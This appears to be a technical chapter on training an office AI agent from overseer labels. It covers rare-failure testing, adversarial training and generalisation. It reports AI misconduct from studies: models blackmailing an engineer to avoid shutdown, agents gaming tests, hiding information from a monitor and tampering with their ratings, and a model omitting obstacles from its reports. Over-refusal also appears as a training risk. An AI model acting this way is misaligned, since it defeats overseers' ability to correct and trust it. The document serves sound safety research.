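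Developers can detect a loss of skill by comparing the agent's performance on ordinary tasks before and after training. A loss of safe behaviour may not appear until much later, when they train the agent for another purpose. The penalised Atari agents kept relapsing as they continued to learn, so developers should repeat the old safety tests after every later round of training, even rounds unrelated to safety.

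Imitation is a sensible way to start training the office agent, with examples of good ordinary work, safe routes past hazards and a small number of refusals. Once a second overseer has checked the flags, the developers can apply KTO to labels on single actions. A label predictor, with or without a cost limit, is worth using only if they can keep supplying it with new labels. All these methods reproduce the overseer's verdicts, so if the overseer approves work that merely looks acceptable, the agent will learn to produce such work.

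| Method | Data needed | Main risk | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating acceptable transcripts | Many transcripts of good work, including hazards avoided and some refusals | The agent learns nothing about dangers that the transcripts leave out | Task success rises but violations don't fall; with too many refusals, task success drops |
| KTO | Separate labels on actions, with enough of both kinds | Heavy weights magnify false alarms, or probability moves to another bad action | Over-refusal of tasks that resemble violations; acceptable actions become less likely too |
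| Predicted label as a penalty | Labels to train the predictor, preferably some rankings, and a reward for the task | The agent exploits the predictor's mistakes | Predicted violations fall, but an overseer reading new transcripts finds as many as before |
| Cost kept under a limit | The same, plus a tolerable level of cost | Many safe actions offset a rare disaster | The multiplier keeps rising and the agent refuses more; or it falls and old violations return |

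## Finding failures the labelled examples did not cover

An agent can match every label in its training data and still do something disastrous in a situation that nobody labelled. The training loss is a sum over the labelled examples, so a situation that accounts for one example in 100,000 hardly affects it, however badly the agent behaves there. Ordinary tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose the office agent destroys something irreplaceable once in 100,000 actions. A test of 1,000 typical actions will find nothing 99% of the time, but if 200 firms each use the agent for 500 actions a day, it will destroy something about once a day.

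Daniel Ziegler of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that a failure can escape testing in two ways. The agent may behave badly only once its situation has clearly changed from training, or it may fail at random, but so rarely that the test is unlikely to catch it. Ziegler was talking about an agent that misbehaves on purpose, but honest mistakes can escape in the same two ways. A longer test helps catch rare random failures but not those that depend on a changed situation, so developers have to look for such situations themselves.

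### How little a clean test shows

If the agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p = 3/n, that chance is about 5%. So if developers see no failure in n runs, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about

3/n.

Three hundred clean runs show only that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of runs, so the same claim takes about 47,000 runs.

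Someone also has to check the runs, and at five minutes per transcript, 30,000 transcripts take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one overseer. If the overseer notices a share c of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(c × n). Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their coding sessions. If the overseer noticed failures at that rate, the developers would need about 220,000 apparently clean runs to get the same bound.

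The calculation is also valid only if the runs come from the situations that matter. If one office task in 100 involves a shared drive, then 30,000 typical runs include about 300 on shared drives, and the bound for those is 1%, not 0.01%. If the firm moves to a new drive system after the test, the 30,000 runs are very weak evidence of how the agent will behave on it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a way to learn more from a test in which the model never fails. A single run shows only whether the model failed, but each query has some probability of producing a failure. Researchers can estimate that probability by running the query many times or, for a specific output, calculate it directly from the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues found that the probability for the riskiest query grows predictably with the number of queries, with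 its logarithm moving towards zero by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the agent fails once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶) at the riskiest of 100 office tasks, and once in 10,000 attempts (10⁻⁴) at the riskiest of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in tasks, the failure rate for the riskiest of 10,000 tasks would be 10^−2.67, or about one in 460 attempts. For the riskiest of 100,000 tasks, it would be 10^−1.78, or about one in 60. The developers would then have good reason to expect failures after release, even if they had not seen any.

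Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in each small test and extrapolated. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000 attempts to extract dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they falsely reassure developers. This method's forecasts of the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The method also worked fairly well for forecasting which standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, but those were multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to them may not match its behaviour.

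The forecasts went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the researchers assumed that the test queries and the real ones came from the same source. The method is also harder to apply to an agent. Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of one particular sentence with little compute, but an office task can go wrong in many ways over dozens of steps, and measuring a one-in-a-million risk by repeating the task takes millions of runs.

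### When no single decision matters much

Rare failures are tolerable in some work. In 2021 Christiano described a *low-stakes* setting, in which a few of the agent's decisions never matter much and only its behaviour over a long period counts. Developers in this setting don't have to anticipate every new situation. When the firm changes its drive system, the agent makes some mistakes, the overseer labels them, and the developers retrain the agent before the mistakes add up to anything serious.

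Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate the mathematical version. Let ρ be the most damage that one decision can do, k the number of decisions the agent makes before retraining on new labels takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. Compared with an agent that always acts as its developers intend, the total loss is then at most a constant times

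ρ × k × √T.

The total loss keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions, because the agent learns from its mistakes. The average loss per decision is at most ρ × k / √T, and this bound halves each time T quadruples.

Suppose a bad decision costs up to 100 dollars. Leaving out the constant, the bound on the average loss per decision is:

| Decisions so far | Retraining takes effect after 1,000 decisions | Retraining takes effect after 10 decisions |
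|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 | $1 |
| 100 million | $10 | $0.10 |
| 10 billion | $1 | $0.01 |

With the longer delay, the bound is useless after a million decisions, since no decision can lose more than 100 dollars anyway. It falls to 1 dollar only after ten billion decisions. With a delay of ten decisions, it falls to 1 dollar after one million. Running many copies of an agent at once lengthens the delay, because they all keep repeating a mistake until the developers retrain them.

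The proof of the bound assumes that the labels are correct and that the loss is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. A neural network's loss has many separate dips, so it is not convex. Christiano expected something similar to hold for neural networks, judging by how training usually goes, but nobody has proved it.

Whether a setting is low-stakes depends partly on how developers arrange it. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company running a research agent in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and hands over a written report, and then the developers reset the data centre. The company evaluates the agent's actions and keeps retraining it throughout its use. The agent can't do much harm between resets, so the company can tolerate a low error rate, even if every error does as much damage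 as it could. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind, because several of its steps depend on unsolved research problems.

An office can do something similar on a smaller scale. If the drive keeps deleted files for thirty days and the agent can't empty the bin, someone can restore a wrongly deleted file in a few minutes. If the mail system holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, an employee can stop some of the bad ones. But retraining comes too late to fix some actions. The firm can't recall a client's file once a stranger has downloaded it, and an agent that can change its own permissions, or the labels it will later train on, can undo both the safeguards and the training.

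### Searching for catastrophes

In 2016, Christiano proposed a method for cases the labelled examples did not cover. Before the agent is put to work, the overseer can judge any transcript, including an invented one, and marks it catastrophic if the agent's decision is terrible and its observations are plausible. Once the agent is at work, nobody has time to check its actions, and a single catastrophe counts as complete failure.

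Before each real task, the developers do the following:

1. They search through every possible environment, run the agent in each one, and show the transcripts to the overseer.
2. If the overseer marks a transcript catastrophic, they add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1, retrain the agent, and go back to step 1.
3. When the search finds no catastrophe, the agent starts the real task.

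For the office agent, one environment might keep the only copies of the signed contracts in a folder called "old stuff". In another, the backup program might report success after copying only half the files. If the agent deletes the contracts or the original files, the transcript becomes a training example for it.

The process eventually stops if the agent is a competent learner. Each return to step 1 gives the agent an example of a mistake it still makes, and a competent learner needs only a limited number of these to find the best policy that avoids catastrophes. When the search finds no more failures, no environment leads the agent to a catastrophe, including the next one it encounters. This is a much stronger result than passing a test, because it holds even if the real task doesn't resemble the earlier ones.

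Nobody can carry out step 1. If the agent could see any of ten things after each action, a 20-step task would have 10²⁰ possible sequences of observations. Working through them at a million a second would take about three million years, and an agent opening a real email could see far more than ten different things.

Christiano suggested replacing the exhaustive search with a trained adversary, a second AI system that plays the environment. The adversary decides what the agent sees, the agent acts, and they take turns until the task ends. If the overseer marks the transcript catastrophic, the adversary receives a reward of +1, the agent receives −1, and the count of games survived returns to zero. Otherwise the adversary receives −1 and they play another game. Once the agent has survived N games in a row, it starts the real task. The hope is that an agent won't cause a catastrophe in the real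 world if a skilled adversary can't provoke it into one.

If an agent survives 300 games at its first attempt, the 3/n rule implies that this adversary succeeds less than about 1% of the time. The bound applies only to this adversary, and one that knows only about forged emails will not discover the half-finished backup. As the agent improves, the adversary wins less often and so has fewer successes to learn from. Filan quotes an extreme case of a failure that no such search would find. A model might misbehave only when a hash of its input begins with 80 zeros, which happens for about one input in 10²⁴, although someone who could inspect the model's weights might spot the trigger.

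Each game also has to be judged, and no person can read hundreds of transcripts before every office task, so developers would have to run the search less often or let a classifier judge the games. The agent could then learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, as the Road Runner agent did with its blocker. Christiano thought adversarial training had serious problems and would not work alone, but that developers could combine it with other techniques.

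The search can end without finding a failure only if some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. When Christiano's proposal appeared on the Alignment Forum, a commenter objected that no such policy may exist if the overseer judges only outcomes, because some environment will show all the firm's contracts as gone whatever the agent does.

Christiano's requirement that a failure involve a bad decision answers the objection, but it also limits what the method can guarantee. At best, the search produces an agent that never takes a step it could have known would be disastrous, so the firm still needs backups against fires and unforeseeable faults.

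### Redwood Research's injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on a small language task, with people as the adversaries. One model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A "catastrophe" was a fourth sentence in which a character was injured. A second model, the classifier, acted as the blocker. It scored each proposed sentence for injury, and the system kept generating sentences until one scored below a threshold. The researchers hoped to make the classifier so reliable that no injury got through.

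They first trained the classifier on 166,210 story excerpts labelled by contractors. The contractors then attacked it in three rounds:

- They wrote their own stories, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would score below 0.05.
- A language model, GPT-3, reworded the successful attacks, and people checked whether the new versions still contained injuries.
- The contractors rewrote stories using a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. When they clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements in order of how far each would lower the score.

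The researchers trained a new classifier after each round, with the successful attacks included. They then timed how long contractors took, on average, to find one failure (95% intervals in brackets):

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on attacks | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

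The training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but someone with the tool could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day, down from about 37. The later classifiers caught most of the attacks that had fooled the earlier ones. Attacks that fooled the last classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so the training had mostly left old gaps open rather than created new ones.

On ordinary stories, the attacks made no measurable difference. The researchers collected 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. With only two misses, the true miss rate could be between about 0.01% and 0.3%, so even a test this large can't show which classifier was safer.

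The low miss rate came mainly from a very strict threshold. The classifiers rejected about a quarter of the harmless examples, yet human raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. The office agent has fewer acceptable alternatives. If the blocker stops it from sending the invoices to the auditor, there may be no other way to do the job.

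Ziegler told Filan the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for a system in which no one could find a failure. It later said its first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one of the researchers used the tool for about 40 minutes and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies on the spot. The classifier gave a 0.10% probability that the sentence involved an injury.

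The team also found that the classifier had learned little from the attacks in its training data. With the threshold at 0.5, it let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted attacks that the researchers had kept out of training, most of which contained injuries. It had only 304 million parameters, and a few thousand attacks may have been too few to teach it the many ways a story can imply that someone is hurt.

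The researchers blamed part of the failure on how they had run the project. They had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so the contractors wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had died the day before. The training data therefore included few blatant injuries that the classifier had missed, and it continued to miss them. The researchers also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could keep using the same trick. They suspected that some of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' writing style. For a similar project, they recommended rewarding attackers for the most serious failures and retraining after every small batch.

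Redwood had also chosen a task in which the classifier could fail because it misunderstood the story. An agent that deletes the only copy of a contract because it misread a file name fails in the same way, and a more capable model may not make that mistake. Redwood was more worried about catastrophes that take skill, such as an agent feeding false data to the people who monitor it. An agent capable of that should also be capable of learning not to do it, so the team wanted later experiments to use tasks in which failures take skill.

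Four years later, the models are far better at reading, but Apollo Research's second set of attacks on Claude Code's classifier showed that training on known attacks still leaves gaps. Automated searches can produce attacks faster than contractors can, but Jones and colleagues point out that a search may turn up failures too rare to happen in practice and may miss common ones because it searches in the wrong place.

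### Whether good behaviour carries over to new settings

Neither a long test nor a determined adversary can cover every situation, so the agent's behaviour in the rest depends heavily on what it learns from the examples it gets. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic, where an earlier generation of models behaved well in conversation but badly as agents. In one test, a model working as a company's email agent discovered that an engineer was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him.

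In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem largely to a gap in the training data. The safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model used no tools. This training had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but its effects did not carry over reliably to models that could act.

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on similar dilemmas. They generated thousands of them, had the model respond, and retrained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had behaved well. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

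| Further training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, with the model's ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right choice, in situations very like the test, removed only a third of the misbehaviour. The researchers then produced examples with reasons by adding an instruction while generating the responses, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and deleting it before training. The model still made the right choice in every example, but it was more likely to explain why the alternative would be wrong. Results were similar when the researchers cut each set to the same number of transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

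The advice examples are the most surprising. In them, a user asks how to handle an awkward situation, perhaps one where breaking a rule would help, and the model gives a careful answer. The model uses no tools and faces no dilemma itself. This set was about a tenth the size of the others and the least like the tests. Most of the benefit came from having a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. So the benefit may come partly from better answers in general, not only from the reasons in them.

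Training on situations close to the test can also cause developers to lose their best way of noticing wider misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that it reduced misbehaviour on the test without improving the model's behaviour in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail there. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

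The researchers also tried an easier change, which helped a little. They added tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations and varied the background instructions. None of the conversations required the tools, yet the model's behaviour in the agent tests improved faster than with the plain conversations alone.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show more directly why reasons might matter. They trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies to express these preferences, using identical examples that fitted either explanation. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more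 pro-American positions on politics.

Labels on file deletions are ambiguous because more than one rule can fit them. An agent that has learned only not to delete contracts may match every label and still delete the only copy of a client's photographs.

Li and colleagues then tried this on agents that learn they are about to be replaced. They trained two larger models first on documents explaining a set of written principles, then on example conversations. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on conversations that included written-out reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. In the second model, this simpler method caught up when given enough conversations, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. Explaining the rules seems to help most when examples are scarce, as they usually are when training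 depends on an overseer's labels.

They also compared ways of writing the rules. With bare rules, one model reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Splitting each rule into more detailed ones cut this to 12%, and explaining the purpose of each rule cut it to 2%. In the other model, the rate fell from 6% to 2% with the more detailed rules and to 0% with explanations. Both changes improved the models' overall behaviour in new situations. The office's deletion requirement could also state its purpose, for instance that the firm may need its signed contracts in a dispute years later.

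These experiments give good reason to train on explanations as well as verdicts, but they did not test the method described here. The models learned to imitate good responses and were not trained on an overseer's "unacceptable" labels. Most of the results come from a few invented scenarios, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its newer models are safer. A model may also behave differently when it recognises it is being tested.

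The developers should test the office agent on whole kinds of situation held back from training, such as everything involving the new drive system or every request from outside the firm. A random tenth of the labelled transcripts would be a poor test, because every situation in it would also appear in the training data. If the agent does much worse on the held-back situations than on familiar work, it has probably learned something narrower than the labelling rule. The overseer can then label the failures and the developers can train on them, but those situations will no longer be new, so the next test will need different ones.

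## When the overseer cannot tell acceptable from unacceptable

Searches and held-back tests reveal a failure only if the overseer recognises it as one. Overseers become less likely to recognise failures as agents take on jobs the overseers couldn't do themselves.

### The weaker judge sets the limit

In his account of approval-directed agents on Arbital, Christiano says that such an agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker judge limits the quality of the agent's decisions. Suppose the office agent works out that a different archive format would halve the firm's storage bill. If the overseer has never heard of the format and marks the conversion unacceptable, the firm keeps paying the higher bill. The agent can also be the weaker judge, for instance when the overseer would approve a better filing system but the agent can't devise one.

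Christiano thought the overseer could partly avoid this problem by judging smaller decisions. With a chess program, the overseer could rate its choices about which lines of play to explore instead of its final move. If the program makes billions of these choices, and a person would approve each one after long thought, the program as a whole can be much smarter than the person. Similarly, the office agent's overseer could label how the agent searched for other copies of a folder, which is easier to judge than whether the folder was safe to delete.

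The agent may not reach the ceiling, though. It ranks actions by the approval it predicts, and it uses its own knowledge only to improve that prediction. If the agent has seen signs that the backup is corrupt but predicts that the overseer will assume the backup is sound, it will delete the originals. An overseer who had seen the same signs would have marked the deletion unacceptable.

### Random and systematic errors

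How much harm wrong labels do depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose the office agent creates 1,000 open links, all of them unacceptable. It makes 800 through the sharing menu, where the transcript shows the words "anyone with the link", and 200 with a typed command. Two overseers label all 1,000, and each wrongly marks 200 acceptable:

| Overseer | Menu links marked acceptable | Command links marked acceptable |
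|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes at random | 160 of 800 | 40 of 200 |
| Can't read the command | 0 of 800 | 200 of 200 |

Both overseers have an error rate of 20%. When the errors are random, 80% of the labels on each kind of link are right, so a classifier that learns the more common label for each kind gets both right. It doesn't need many labels. With five labels on one kind of link, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time, and with 25 labels, about once in 2,700 times.

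When the overseer can't read the command, her labels train the agent to treat command links as acceptable, and more labels reinforce this. Training also makes menu links rarer. If open links help the agent finish its work, it will probably make more of them with the command. Once it makes all its open links that way, the overseer's error rate on them is 100%, even though her judgement hasn't changed.

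Random errors don't average out when training gives one kind of label much more weight than the other. If developers give "unacceptable" labels the heavy weights that KTO can require, randomly mislabelling a harmless action as unacceptable 1% of the time can cancel most of the effect of its correct labels.

Labelling the same actions twice helps identify random errors, since those change from one reading to the next. Finding systematic errors requires evidence from outside the transcript, such as the drive's sharing settings.

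### What the agent learns from the labels

Two rules could explain the labels of the overseer who can't read the command. "Do not create open links" fits all but 200 of the 1,000 labels, and "Do not create open links that the overseer would mark unacceptable" fits them all. Training rewards whatever fits the labels, so it favours the second rule. The rules lead to different behaviour only where her judgement is mistaken, and in those cases her labels support the wrong rule.

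One idea is to learn from the overseer's corrections of her own labels. Developers would trust her labels in familiar situations. In less familiar ones, she sometimes changes her quick judgments after careful thought, and a learning algorithm could learn the patterns in those mistakes. It would then predict her mistakes in situations so strange that she wouldn't notice them even after careful thought. But nobody could check those predictions, and it isn't clear what a correct label would be in a situation that no person can judge.

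Correcting the agent one behaviour at a time has a related problem. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a system whose best-scoring action is X. When its developers add a penalty meant to cover X, the system switches to X′, the most similar action that escapes the penalty. The office agent did this on a small scale. After one "unacceptable" label on deleting the contracts, most of the probability lost by that action went to emptying the bin.

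*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* illustrates the problem with a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and then a red one. The post suggests treating these prohibitions as examples from which the robot learns a general rule against breaking vases. More ambitiously, the robot might generalise from rules against vacuuming the cat and bleaching paintings to a rule against imprisoning small children. The post also warns that the robot might simply learn "Manipulate the human". *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) links the problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it.

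A commenter on the vase post was more hopeful, because neural networks tend to find simple patterns before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of forbidden colours. Another commenter replied that this helps only when the unwanted rule is more complicated than the intended one. If people give the reward by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the data may be that reward comes from the button. The post's author seems to have accepted the objection, later replying in agreement and disowning the post.

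The hopeful argument probably holds for the office agent's ordinary deletions. After a hundred labels on irreplaceable files, the agent is likely to learn something broader than a list of file names. But where the overseer makes systematic mistakes, the same argument works against the developers, because "what the overseer would mark acceptable" is a simpler description of the labels than the true rule plus a list of her errors.

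### Marking whatever the overseer does not understand

The overseer could mark anything she doesn't understand unacceptable, including every typed command, until somebody explains it. This would have stopped the 200 command links, but it would also forbid many harmless actions. Suppose she can't follow 100 of every 1,000 actions, and five of those 100 are harmful. Marking all 100 unacceptable prevents the five harmful actions but also forbids the other 95, which may well include the work the firm wanted an agent for.

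Some useful actions also work for reasons that nobody can easily discover. The agent might have learned from thousands of past emails that a certain wording gets invoices paid sooner, though nobody can say why. The overseer could approve the wording because of its record, but would know only about the effects that somebody measured. Waiting for a more capable overseer may not help either, because by then the agent will be proposing actions that are even harder to understand.

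Even a simple action like sending an invoice has some consequences that the overseer can foresee and others that she can't, so she can't sort actions cleanly into those people understand and those they don't. She might instead ask how she would rate an action if she had thought of it herself. People often make decisions this way, and most of the consequences they overlook are accidental. But training an agent for approval steers it towards the actions that the overseer overrates.

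Christiano called the underlying problem *informed oversight*. The overseer has to be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good its action is. His original example is an overseer who wants an agent to create original art but can't tell it from plagiarism. Suppose the agent learned to draw by studying millions of pictures and now copies an obscure woodcut. To catch it, the overseer would have to search everything the agent might have copied, even though the agent needed only one source. A cleverer overseer would still miss the plagiarism if it didn't know about the woodcut. Because copying is easier than inventing, training is likely to favour copying if the overseer labels both "acceptable".

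The same thing could happen with more at stake in an office, where the agent might write a market report for one client using three pages it remembers from a confidential report for another. An overseer who read the transcript of the present task would see only good writing, so access to the complete transcript is not enough to tell whether the agent's behaviour is acceptable. Christiano later gave the example of an agent defending a computer network, where the overseer can watch every bit that crosses the network and still have almost no idea whether the agent is causing trouble.

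The overseer could ask the agent to explain itself, but training would then reward explanations that convince her, whether or not they are true. The agent can also mislead her without intending to. Training reinforces whatever behaviour she approves, so an agent may learn to copy woodcuts without reasoning about her at all, and someone who searched its reasoning for a plan to deceive her would find nothing.

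### Experiments on training against human judgement

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score highly on a stand-in for human ratings. Earlier researchers had often produced misleading models on purpose, by instructing them to deceive or by designing a faulty reward. Wen and colleagues used common training methods and did not encourage the model to mislead anyone.

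In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward learned from general preferences between chatbots' replies. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

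In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program on their own test cases. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the reward at 1 if a program passed the two simplest available tests and 0 otherwise. This is close to training on a hurried overseer's labels of acceptable and unacceptable. To find out which programs were correct, the researchers used a full set of tests, about 34 per problem.

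Training made the evaluators approve more of the models' work, but the work was hardly more often correct:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
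| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed. The trained question-answering models learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

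The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, so carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation. But three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length, so the results apply better to overseers in a hurry than to overseers who couldn't have found the answer at all. Still, the people whose judgements of arguments supplied the first reward had no time limit, and training on their verdicts also produced a model that misled others.

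Wen and colleagues also tried a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe scored 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, where guessing would score 50%. It did no better than guessing on the models that had become misleading through ordinary training. A detector tested only on deliberate deception may therefore fail on the misleading behaviour that approval training produces by itself.

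These were small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and none of them acted as an agent over many steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) used a newer model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, in short tasks where the agent could affect how its own work would be judged. In one task, the agent wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. It earned reward for making the tests valid and correct, but no extra reward for covering the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that a trivial program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its score on good tests it hadn't seen was low.

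In another task, the agent rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan. The applicant's nationality affected whether the decision earned reward, and a monitor looked for references to it. The agent learned to hide the nationality in the rewritten text in a form the monitor didn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues designed both tasks to bring out this kind of behaviour, so the results don't show how often it happens in commercial training. Current agents do give incomplete accounts of their work. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra left known obstacles out of its reports, but that finding alone doesn't show whether training for approval was the cause.

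An organisation can repeat Wen and colleagues' comparison on a small scale, using tasks whose correct results it already knows. It should measure the share of the agent's bad work that overseers approve, both before and after each round of training. If that share rises along with overall approval, the agent has become more convincing rather than better at the tasks.

### When the agent can influence its labels

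An agent that works in the firm's files and messages may be able to change the overseer's verdict directly. It could edit the log she reads, or write to her in a way that puts her in a generous mood. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls this tampering, and gives the example of a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction, which might gradually make the user easier to satisfy. Ordinary training rewards tampering because the agent receives the rating after its action has taken effect, and the rating reinforces that same action.

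If the overseer rated every action before the agent carried it out, as the overseers of the Atari agents did, an action couldn't distort its own rating. But then somebody has to be present at every step. *Decoupled approval* has a similar effect without anyone having to keep up with the agent. At each step:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It separately draws a second action from the same policy, which it doesn't carry out, and submits that one to the overseer.
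3. The overseer's rating changes the probability of the submitted action only.

Suppose the office agent can file the invoices, which the overseer would rate 1, or edit the review log, which she would rate 0. Editing the log adds 5 to the next rating the agent receives.

| Action carried out | Action rated | Rating received |
|---|---|---|
| File the invoices | File the invoices | 1 |
| File the invoices | Edit the log | 0 |
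| Edit the log | File the invoices | 6 |
| Edit the log | Edit the log | 5 |

In ordinary training, the overseer always rates the action the agent carried out, so filing earns 1, editing earns 5, and the agent learns to edit the log. With decoupled approval, if the agent picks each action half the time, all four rows are equally common. Filing then has an average rating of 3.5 and editing has 2.5, so filing leads by 1, just as it would if the agent couldn't tamper.

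#### Why the distortion cancels

Write k for the rated action in a situation s, δ(s, k) for the overseer's true rating, and c for the distortion caused by the action carried out. The training step moves the weights by an amount proportional to

(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇log π(k | s),

where ∇log π(k | s) is the change in the weights that makes k more likely. Because the agent draws the two actions independently, the average of this splits into

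E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)].

The last factor is zero. Probabilities add up to 1, so pushing up every action in proportion to how often the policy chooses it doesn't change the policy. The agent therefore receives the same training step as it would have from honest ratings, even if the overseer doesn't detect the tampering or know that it is possible.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Two-valued labels don't fit this assumption exactly, because tampering can at worst turn every label into "acceptable". If "acceptable" counts as 1 and "unacceptable" as 0, and the agent edits the log half the time, filing averages 1 and editing averages 0.5, so the agent still learns to file, but from a weaker signal. If one edit permanently changed all later labels to "acceptable", every action would score 1 and the agent would learn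 nothing further.

Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise only its own rating. Suppose editing the log adds 5 to the rating for editing the log and nothing to the rating for filing. If the agent edits the log with probability p, the rating for editing averages 5p and the rating for filing averages 1, so filing has the higher average only when p is below 20%. Uesato and colleagues likewise expect that the method could still work if the agent rarely chooses such actions at first. Developers therefore have a reason to start decoupled training before the agent often tampers.

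#### Results in a simulated world

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D world where the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large one, worth 10, lies behind a door, and collecting it ends the episode. The agent receives each rating as the distance between two blocks in the same world, so it can change the rating by moving a block. They trained the agent with two standard algorithms: policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and Q-learning, which learns a value for each action.

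| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action carried out, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
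| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably the rate at which an agent knocks into them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

Penalising tampering failed, as the vase example suggests it would. The researchers' detector had fired in every episode where an earlier agent tampered. An agent trained against it learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

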